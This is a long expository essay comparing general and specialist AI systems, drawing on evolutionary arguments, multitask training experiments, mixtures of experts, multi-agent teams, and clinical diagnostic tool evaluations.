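Humans live on every continent and have reshaped much of the planet, but Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that this record is too short to show whether general intelligence is extremely valuable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million, or 1,500 times as long. Cleverness also does not seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, the surviving animals tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals'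 brains grew larger after the extinction.

Klotz also separates what is good for an individual from what is good for its lineage. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Only humans have developed ways to destroy themselves, such as nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks an artificial general intelligence would bring similar dangers even if its goals matched ours, because it could change the world in ways nobody could fully predict.

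This argument's main weakness is that it relies on one lineage. No other species has human-level intelligence, so we can't tell whether the dangers come from intelligence or from something else about humans. Horseshoe crabs are an unusual success, since countless other species without intelligence died out. They are also a group of species, so comparing them with a single species is unfair. Klotz acknowledges the short record and the bias toward survivors, and claims only that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven.

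The optimistic view also relies on a single lineage, which weakens it. Any creature able to ask whether intelligence is useful will find that intelligence evolved in its own ancestors, however rarely that happens. Our existence therefore proves that human-level breadth is possible, but not that its benefits usually exceed its costs.

Klotz's account of when large brains are useful is more relevant to choosing between AI systems, in a hospital for example, than survival over millions of years. Large brains help in environments that change quickly, but in stable ones they waste energy that could go into growth or reproduction. The break-even example led to a similar division between rare and common tasks. Much of the danger Klotz describes comes from being able to act on the world, so it is an argument against autonomy at least as much as against breadth.

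### Different costs for engineers

Animals have to carry their brains around and feed them. The human brain is about 2% of body mass but uses around 20% of the body's energy at rest, and nerve tissue needs fuel even when idle. Yudkowsky suggests that this is one reason evolution reused sensory areas for thinking where a human designer might have added a separate system. A company can store a thousand specialist models cheaply and run each one only when somebody needs it, so it has less reason to make one network do everything.

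Engineers can also copy what a system has learned, as Broderick pointed out, which spreads the fixed cost of either a narrow or a general system over many copies. *Response to Blake Richards* adds that a general AI could copy itself and give each copy a different part of a project. It wouldn't need to be good at folding proteins or directing traffic if it could work out how to build a system for each. The skills needed to build those systems overlap a great deal, even though the tasks have little in common. The general AI could still rely on narrow systems for the everyday work.

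Programs can also exchange huge files in moments, whereas human specialists have to explain things to each other in words. But a program can't use information it has no way to represent, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's example of the drilled milling machine showed. Moving data between machines also takes longer than moving it within a chip. Clune and colleagues mention another group's finding that connection costs produced modules in simulated chip designs as well. Some of the reasons modules evolved therefore apply to computers too, but the best size for a module depends on the hardware, so engineers can't learn it from the brain.

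Human designers can also build things in a different order from evolution. Every step in evolution has to be useful at the time, so our ancestors acquired many specialized parts long before they had general intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that human designers can plan ahead, and expected them to start with a crude general system and improve it. Developers of language models have done roughly that, and many companies now make specialist products from the results. But the developers did it by training large neural networks, which Yudkowsky had considered useful tools but no substitute for the carefully designed set of interdependent parts he recommended starting from.

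## Training one model on many tasks or one model on each

How much sharing helps or harms in an experiment depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal. If a shared model is the same size as each of 26 specialists, the specialists together have 26 times as many parameters. If it is as large as all of them combined, each use takes far more computation than running one specialist. Researchers face the same problem when they try to equalize data or computing.

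### Twenty-six Atari games

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so an agent can practice inside the predictions instead of the real environment. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, May 2026) compared world models for 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 recorded steps, or about two hours of play, from each game. Kim trained a separate model on each game and shared models on all 26.

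The single-game models predicted better than a shared model of the same depth and width in all four games that Kim uses for the comparison. Kim attributes this to the shared model having to divide its capacity among 26 games that work in different ways.

Making a single-game model larger, however, sometimes made its predictions worse. As Kim increased the depth from 2 layers to 96, predictions improved in 12 games and soon stopped changing in six. In another six, the larger models did worse because they fitted the recordings too closely. In the last two, Pong and Qbert, predictions got worse and then recovered at the largest size. Once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data, making it even larger, up to 1.2 billion parameters, improved its predictions or left them unchanged in every game.

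The main confound is that the shared model learned from 26 times as much data, and more data reduces overfitting whatever its source. Kim therefore ran a small test that fixed the total data at 100,000 steps. Models that learned only Amidar, a maze game, began to overfit between 12 and 24 layers. When Kim replaced half of the Amidar recordings with recordings of Assault, a shooting game, predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers. Using Gopher recordings instead helped much less. Variety therefore seems to protect against overfitting, though the evidence is limited to two pairs of games.

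Even with this protection, the shared model never outperformed the specialists. It also had fewer parameters than the specialists combined, since 26 specialists with 24 layers each have about 2 billion in total. Kim trained game-playing agents only inside the single-game models, so we don't know how much the difference in prediction would affect how well an agent plays.

### Robots that practice together or separately

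Two robotics papers from November 2026 seem to conflict on whether to share one model across tasks. Both are about robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a general policy that could pick up household objects in a simulator about 30% of the time. They let it practice on between 1 and 144 tasks, each involving a particular object in a particular room. Policies that practiced a single task ended up slightly better at it than policies that practiced many. But one run covering 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs to achieve about the same average improvement, with the same number of practice attempts.

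That saving applied only to the steps used to train a critic, a network much smaller than the policy. The critic scored the policy's proposed movements so that the robot could choose the best one, while the policy itself stayed frozen. Sharing did not reduce the number of practice attempts, which might cost more than the training steps on a real robot.

Training one policy on many tasks helped more with new tasks. Policies that practiced one task often got worse at picking up other objects. When practice was varied enough, policies trained with the two methods that used a critic did better than the original policy on objects they had never practiced with, by up to 39 percentage points.

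*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) found that separate training worked better for robot policies tested on 100 simulated household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs and laying floor tiles. Over ten trials of each task, a single shared model succeeded 27.2% of the time. A bank of policies with the same basic design, each trained on a subset of the tasks, succeeded 40.6% of the time.

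It is unclear how much of this difference came from specialization. The researchers used earlier evaluations to choose a policy for each task, along with settings such as how many movements the robot makes before it looks again. Choosing the best of several policies for each task can raise the success rate even if none is a specialist. The bank also had more parameters than the shared model, and the researchers did not match the amount of computing used for each. They acknowledge these limits and leave a matched comparison for later work.

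The specialists also benefited from broad training. In a separate test on 12 of the tasks, a policy that started from a general model of images and language succeeded 13.3% of the time. A policy that started from weights trained on robot actions in all 100 tasks, and was then trained on the same 12, succeeded 39.7% of the time. It may therefore be best to train these robots broadly first and specialize them afterward, as with adapted general models.

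Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Korniak and colleagues' tasks were all versions of picking something up, while the household tasks required long sequences of many different skills. When Korniak and colleagues tested a second, much more varied set of tasks, single-task policies seemed to have a larger advantage, and practice no longer helped with unfamiliar tasks.

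### Four languages, two winners

Languages make a cleaner test because the task, predicting text, is always the same. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) report 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for a model's average prediction error in each language:

**error = *L* + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β**

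*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text in each language. *L* is error that no model could remove, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The middle term is error due to the model's limited size. Doubling the number of languages increases it by about 8%, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. The last term is error due to limited text. Doubling the number of languages reduces it by about 3%, because some of what the model learns from one language helps with another.

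Suppose a company needs models for four languages. We count a single-language model's size, training text and training compute as one unit each. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training text.

| Option | Total parameters | Total training text | Training computing | Computing per use | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four single-language models | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Standard |
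| One shared model, same size and training as one specialist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Worse |
| One shared model, enlarged to match the specialists | 1.4 | 2.74 | 3.84 | 1.4 | Standard |

Suppose a company can train one model on four languages or a specialist model on each. If all the models are the same size and train on the same amount of text, the specialists perform better, because the shared model has less capacity for each language and sees only a quarter as much text in it. But training the four specialists takes four times as much computing. With an equal total computing budget, the shared model performs better. Longpre and colleagues estimate that it can match all four specialists with 1.4 times the parameters of one and 2.74 times the text, which takes about 3.84 times the computing needed to train one specialist, compared with 4 times for all four.

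A slight error in the fitted formula could reverse the 4% saving in computing, but the savings in storage and text are much larger. With 50 languages, the formula implies that a shared model needs about 17 units of text and 44 units of computing, instead of 50 of each.

However, the larger shared model takes 40% more computing each time somebody uses it. Processing a token takes roughly a third as much computing as training on it. The four-language model's saving in training would disappear once users had processed about 1.2 times as much text as one specialist trained on, and beyond that the specialists would use less computing overall. A popular service would pass this point quickly, so the comparison depends on volume, as in the break-even formula.

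The formula averages over languages that fared differently. English lost the most from sharing a model, since training on other languages helps with English less than training on English helps with them. The formula also measures how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are.

### Five skills in one model

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests skills that differ more than languages do: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. The researchers first gave a 4-billion-parameter language model some training in all five. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train one specialist for each skill and one model on all five.

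The joint model scored higher than the relevant specialist on six of nine tests. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, for example, it scored 81.2%, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist. The joint model did worse on both coding tests and slightly worse on one of the two science tests. Training it took about 10,000 hours of processor time, while training the five specialists took about 15,800 in total. When the researchers halved the specialists' training to make the budgets similar, the joint approach scored an average of 4.15 points higher.

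This is the strongest evidence among these experiments for sharing one model across tasks, because the joint model used fewer resources and often performed better. But every model began with the same broad training, so the experiment doesn't show that a specialist built from scratch would do worse.

The result also depends on how developers divide the training. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. With 20 billion tokens for each approach, one jointly trained model did worse than four specialists that the researchers trained separately and then merged. The researchers think the joint model spent too little of its training on the mathematics, code and instructions that the tests covered.

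### What models lose when they specialize

A company that tunes a general model for one field may damage its other abilities. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, using Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They tuned copies of it on chemistry, university physics, or translation between English and eight less common languages. Tuning could change every layer in some copies and only selected layers in others. They also tested the copies on unrelated reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks.

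| Field | Trained task: before | All layers tuned | Selected layers tuned | Unrelated tests: before | All layers tuned | Selected layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 19.3 | 59.7 | 29.6 | 42.2 | 33.6 | 44.0 |
| Physics | 90.2 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 42.2 | 16.3 | 38.5 |
| Translation | 29.5 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 42.2 | 6.9 | 39.1 |

Tuning every layer on physics gained half a point in physics and lost about 26 points elsewhere. Tuning only selected layers gained more and lost less. In translation, it kept nearly all of the improvement from tuning every layer and most of the model's other abilities. The choice was difficult only in chemistry, where tuning every layer improved performance on the trained task about four times as much as tuning selected layers did.

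These losses may have occurred because the model stopped reasoning before it answered, rather than because it lacked capacity. The training examples contained answers without any reasoning. After Tu and colleagues tuned every layer on chemistry, only 9% of the model's responses to chemistry questions contained a complete passage of reasoning, compared with 88% before.

A hospital that wants a tool only for billing codes may not care whether it can still write software. But tuning a model for one task can also make it worse at related ones. Full tuning on the chemistry exercises reduced scores on broader chemistry tests from 60.2 to 57.7. Such a specialist might do well on routine cases and fail on unusual ones, which was Lenat and Feigenbaum's complaint about expert systems.

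The training method also affects whether learning one field helps or harms performance in others. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a small language model on mathematics, science, logic or coding. When the model learned by imitating correct answers, it gained an average of 4.0 points in the chosen field and lost 5.1 in each of the others. With reinforcement learning, it gained 6.8 points in the chosen field and 2.3 in the others. Reinforcement learning changed the model's parameters far less, and the changes for different fields hardly overlapped.

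The order of training also mattered. When the model learned the four fields one after another by imitation, its logic score fell from 31% to 9%. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the fields, imitation improved its scores in all four. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for much larger ones. But the experiment shows that learning a new skill can damage an old one even when the model has the capacity for both.

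### When tasks help each other

Model size affects whether transfer is positive or negative. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for a system that can store only a limited number of bits about its input. A specialist stores only the features that its own tasks need, while a generalist stores some information about every feature. With few bits, the specialist benefits more from each one. But its error eventually stops falling as bits are added, because it uses none of them to store the features it ignores. If later tasks need those features, a generalist with enough bits does better.

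In the language experiments, the penalty for adding languages also shrank as models grew. This suggests that comparisons between small models may overstate how much breadth hurts the largest ones. But size may not always remove the penalty, since a generalist model with 1.2 billion parameters did not overtake the specialists on Atari.

How closely the tasks are related also matters. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders the others when a model learns two at once. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. But in models with 2 billion parameters, even pairs that shared a writing system interfered slightly on average, scoring −0.23 on a scale where zero means no effect, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted the effect in the other direction.

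Similarly, the robots trained with the critic-based method that also updated the policy became much better at picking up forks and knives once their practice included spatulas, which need a similar grip. But people can't always tell which tasks will be similar for a model. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) compared training on several vision tasks at once with training on each separately. Training on them all at once helped the model separate foreground objects from their background, but it made the model's estimates of the 3D positions of people's joints much worse. Both tasks involve finding things in video, so a developer might have expected them to help each other.

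Finally, a task gains more from training on other tasks when it has little data of its own. Longpre and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of text in one language. Some started from scratch and others from a model already trained on many languages. The models with the multilingual start did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which makes sense for a developer who can download one free.

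Few organizations have that much text about a single field. A hospital with a million clinical notes of a thousand tokens each would have about a billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the lowest crossover point. The crossover point may be different for medical notes, since they are not a separate language, but it would have to be more than a hundred times lower for the hospital to do better by training a model from scratch.

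## Systems assembled from specialised parts

A developer who has trained several specialised parts still has to make them work as one system. The developer can join the parts so tightly that they train together inside a single network, or so loosely that they only exchange messages in English. Loose designs are easier to change, because the developer can replace one part without retraining the rest, but each part has access to less of the others' work.

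### Experts inside one network

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. At certain layers, these models have several alternative blocks of parameters (the "experts") and a small router, where an ordinary model has a single block that processes every token. The router multiplies the numbers that represent a token in its context by a table of learned weights, which gives each expert a score. The model then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. The same process repeats at the next such layer, often with different experts. The router is trained together with the rest of the network.

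Using only part of a model for each token reduces serving cost. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. The developer still has to train and store all 47 billion.

Mistral's researchers looked in Mixtral for the division by subject that the word "expert" suggests, such as one block for law and another for biology, and mostly didn't find it. The router sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to nearly the same mix of experts, and the patterns that did appear had more to do with form, such as the indentation in computer code. The experts in Drexler's translation example also specialized in features of language. A mixture of experts is therefore a general model that takes less computation to run, not a set of narrow tools. It probably contains no "billing expert" that a company could remove and sell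 to a hospital.

### Specialists that train apart

In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) deliberately gave each expert a subject that people would recognise, training three copies of a small language model (410 million parameters each) separately on computer code, science and fiction. Kumaresan then trained a router for 500 steps to combine their predictions. The combined system's prediction error was 7.7% lower than the best specialist's.

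That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it averages the error over all three subjects and each specialist was trained on only one. A single model of the same size trained on all three had an average error only about 0.5% higher than the combined system's. The single model was worse at code and science but better at fiction.

The combined system also takes about three times as much compute to run as one specialist, because all three specialists process every token. Together they have 1.23 billion parameters. Kumaresan tested a single model with 1.4 billion, which should take only slightly more compute to run than the combined system, and its error was 10.9% lower than the best specialist's. An organization that can collect all the data in one place should therefore probably train one larger model.

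Separate training is more attractive when data can't be pooled. Hospitals that aren't allowed to combine patient records could each train a copy of a model and share only the finished model. This wouldn't guarantee privacy, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. When Kumaresan combined specialist models for medical, legal and patent texts, the error was 10.2% lower than the best specialist's. With specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, it was 21.8% lower. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

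The method works well only if all the specialists start from the same version of the same general model. Otherwise the router is less able to pick the right specialist. So joining specialists this way doesn't avoid the fixed cost of a general model, though contributors can start from one that somebody else has released.

### Teams of agents

In looser designs, complete models pass text to one another. Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Ida Momennejad described one in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their planner has separate modules for jobs that neuroscientists associate with the front of the brain, such as dividing a goal into steps, predicting the result of a move and noticing errors. Each module is a language model with its own instructions. The planner solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi more often than the same model did alone, but it called the model many more times per puzzle,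 so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing rather than the modules.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold computing constant. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, both alone and in teams, with the same tools and the same limit on the total number of steps. They compared four kinds of team:

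- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program pastes their answers together.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator divides up the task and checks the results.
- In a peer team, the agents discuss the task until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets agents talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Best team |
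|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (centralized) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (peer) |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (peer) |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, because one can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator needs only their conclusions. Crafting an object in the video game Minecraft is not so naturally divided. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone on the grid and crafts the wall. The teams gave one agent the job of researching the recipe and another the job of checking the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything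 necessary, and the messages between agents used up steps that the team needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb, since peer teams did slightly better than single agents at office work, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Their statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

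Every agent in these experiments was a general model, so the results measure the cost of dividing up work, which is part of integration cost, but not the benefit of giving each part to a better specialist.

### The same budget for one agent

Limiting the number of steps didn't make the budgets equal. Kim and colleagues estimate that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

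Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead fixed the number of tokens each system could use for reasoning. Their questions required linking several facts, such as an author's birthplace and the river that runs through it. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for a debating team and 37.6% for a team whose members each took one step. At every limit above the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for either approach to produce useful reasoning.

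Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has read and worked out, and *M* a message based on *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then:

***I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)**

A summary of a patient's record can't contain more information about the diagnosis than the record itself. But a model may overlook things in a long record, so a good summary can still help it. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams of agents to catch up with a single agent when the single agent makes poor use of its context. The case for a single agent also assumes that it has access to all the information, which it doesn't when hospitals can't share records.

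A simpler alternative to a team is a vote, in which the developer asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine earlier studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below votes or other single-agent methods with a comparable budget. In one of those studies, debate among five agents produced worse results than a vote on the answers they had given beforehand. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate raised this to 71.5%, but a vote on the original five answers would have scored 74.7%.

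Debate is also expensive, because agents have to read each other's answers. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers before replying. If *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single prompt and answer, the debate costs as much as this number of separate answers:

***K* × *T* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r***

With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, that is 10 + 10 = 20. A vote among five answers would use a quarter as many tokens. Agents in larger teams have more to read. On web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, while the team's total kept increasing.

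Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows how discussion can reduce accuracy. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it, while 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. If 60% start out right, 12% of all agents switch to the right answer and 6% switch away from it, so accuracy rises to 66%. If 90% start out right, only 3% switch to the right answer and 9% switch away from it, so accuracy falls to 84%. At these rates, discussion helps only when fewer than 75% of the agents start out right. This may partly explain why teams help less as single agents improve.

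Communication can help more when agents hold different evidence, but only if they use that evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence for a four-choice question and let them debate. The debating agents did worse than agents that received irrelevant messages, and worse than guessing. The experiment used one open-weight model, so stronger models may do better.

### One model playing five doctors

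Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses a team for a task in which gathering evidence costs money. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request everything else from another model, which holds the full case file. A single language model plays all five doctors on the panel:

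1. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
2. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
3. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
4. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
5. Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

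After a debate, the panel questions the patient, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Unless it has made a diagnosis, it starts another round with the new information.

OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, and the tests and physician visits it ordered cost an average of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184 when Nori and colleagues set the system up for maximum accuracy. These figures don't include the cost of running the model. The comparison also favors the panel, because the short prompt for o3 alone didn't mention cost. Telling o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have saved some of the money.

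Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. They covered the same number of difficult cases, plus 325 emergency-department cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On the difficult cases, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% at about $8,400 per case. Adding the panel raised the score by about four percentage points and cut that cost by about $3,000, UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports. The panel also raised the score of a weaker model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. That is still about 10 points below GPT-5 alone, so switching from Gemini to GPT-5 would have raised the score more than adding the panel did.

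Newer models don't always gain less from the panel, though. GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to almost 87% on the difficult cases with the panel, according to Inc. Russia. Oddly, GPT-5.5 alone did worse than GPT-5, perhaps because the short prompt suited it badly. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% with or without the panel, at a similar cost. A hospital would therefore get most of the benefit by using the panel only for difficult cases, if it could recognize them in advance.

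Doctorina, a commercial system with separate components for clinical reasoning, talking to patients and writing up the result, had a smaller advantage. Its developers tested it on 150 invented consultations in Polish (*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026). Doctorina's main diagnosis was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best general model, Kimi K3, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on treatment plans. Nkansah and colleagues did not test Doctorina's underlying models alone, so it is unclear how much the division into components helped.

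### Societies of small models

The agents in these teams are large general models or are built from them. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the large model with a society of small ones. They think current language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise rules. For other fields, they would first write down the subject's structure, for example as a knowledge graph (a network of facts such as "drug A interacts with drug B"). Software would then turn the graph into training exercises for a small specialist model.

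A small general model would act as the router. Given a question about a new drug, it might send one part to a biochemistry model and another to a legal model, and those two models would then reconcile their answers. Shared graphs would give the models a common language. Attempts to connect expert systems failed because each system simplified the world differently. Shared graphs could help with this problem, but only for facts that the graphs can express. The router would also have to detect that a question about a drug raises a legal issue, which may take more general knowledge than a small model has.

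Belova and colleagues expect each query to use orders of magnitude less energy, because only the relevant specialists would run. They also expect the specialists to fit on phones. Both claims are projections from the design rather than measurements of a working society. The paper cites successes by specialized systems, such as AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad problems by combining a learned model with a program that makes geometric deductions. But AlphaGeometry is one specialist, so its success doesn't show that many specialists can divide a question and agree on an answer.

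The energy saving depends on how many specialists each query needs and what they replace. Suppose a router with 4 billion parameters and two specialists with 8 billion each process about the same amount of text. Together they use 20 billion parameters per token, more than Mixtral's 13 billion. To cut computing a hundredfold, they would have to replace a general model that used 2 trillion parameters per token. A system that sent most queries to one tiny specialist would save much more. But mixtures of experts already leave most of their parameters idle, so comparing specialists with a general model that uses all its parameters would exaggerate the benefit.

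### How errors build up

When a task has several steps, small error rates add up. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is:

**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77**

A single model that works through the same five steps has the same problem. A composed system adds the risk that something important gets lost between steps, like the reason a drug is "unsafe" in the leukemia example. If each of the four handoffs loses something essential 2% of the time, the chance of success falls from 77% to 71%. To make up for this, specialists would have to reduce the error rate at each step from 5% to about 3.5%. Dividing the work is therefore worthwhile only if the specialists are considerably better at their steps than a general model.

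Checking can help much more. Suppose, leaving handoff losses aside, that a checker catches 80% of the mistakes after each step and the system repeats a step once when the checker finds a mistake. Each step is then right 98.8% of the time, and the chance of success rises from 77% to 94%. If the same checker looks only at the final result, and the system repeats all five steps once when it finds a mistake, the chance of success is 91%. Checking at the end takes fewer checks, but the system repeats an average of 0.9 steps per task instead of 0.2.

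The checker has to catch mistakes that the worker doesn't notice. If it is a copy of the worker, shares its blind spots and catches only 20% of mistakes, checking after every step raises the chance of success to 81%. A program that tests code or looks up a drug's maximum dose may be a better checker than another language model, because it fails in different ways.

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checks the work. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The estimate of extra work also didn't significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

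### When to divide the work

A team of agents is most likely to beat a single model when its members can collect different information at the same time and return short results that somebody can check. A hospital investigating a patient's unexplained symptoms could have one agent search the medical literature, another go through old scan reports and a third look for similar cases. A team is less suited to writing the discharge summary, because what belongs in one paragraph depends on the rest of the patient's stay. A single model that can read the whole record should write the summary, unless the record is so long that the model starts to miss things.

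A purpose-built tool is better than either arrangement for checking two drugs for a known interaction, because the task needs no plan or discussion and the hospital does it thousands of times a day. The tool can take the two names and return an answer in one step. If it is right 99% of the time, it is more accurate than the five-step process, with or without a good checker, and it costs much less to run. It loses this advantage when a case falls outside its design, for example if a patient is taking a herbal remedy that isn't in its database. A general model can handle both kinds of case by calling the tool for ordinary prescriptions and investigating the exceptions itself.

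## Head-to-head tests of general models and specialist products

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared general models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that many US doctors use to look up medical evidence, and reached opposite conclusions. OpenEvidence is a language model that searches journal articles and guidelines and bases its answers on what it finds. UpToDate Expert AI, a competitor that one of the groups also tested, works similarly. These comparisons test specialization only at the last step of development.

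### Two studies of doctors' questions

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, began with 1,000 test items. Half were multiple-choice exam questions, and half came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rules for scoring the replies. The general models outperformed the clinical tools, but a reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that no physician had judged the answers.

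The researchers, most of them at the hospital system NYU Langone Health, therefore added 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked a private version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The researchers' replies in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) give averages of 3.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.54 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

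OpenEvidence lost many of its points on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. It averaged about 3.37 on the other three qualities, assuming all four counted equally. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up.

The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians compared two unlabeled answers side by side on accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of verification and completeness, and could call them equal. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria.

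| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from NYU's private version of GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Grading | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
| Who ran the grading | The researchers | OpenEvidence |
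| Higher rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues' main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. For example, physicians thought OpenEvidence was more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. Among physicians who saw the answers without citations, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy averaged 24.7 points across all three opponents. This figure reflects how often physicians thought its answers were more accurate, not how many fewer mistakes it made. Many of the preferences were slight, and when only "much better" counted as a win, the difference fell to 9.6 points.

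### Why the results differ

Changes in the general models can't fully explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. OpenEvidence may have improved between them, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell.

The source of the questions probably matters more. General models did better on questions that doctors had asked a general model, and OpenEvidence did better on those they had asked OpenEvidence. Doctors may learn what each kind of tool is good at and choose accordingly. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion.

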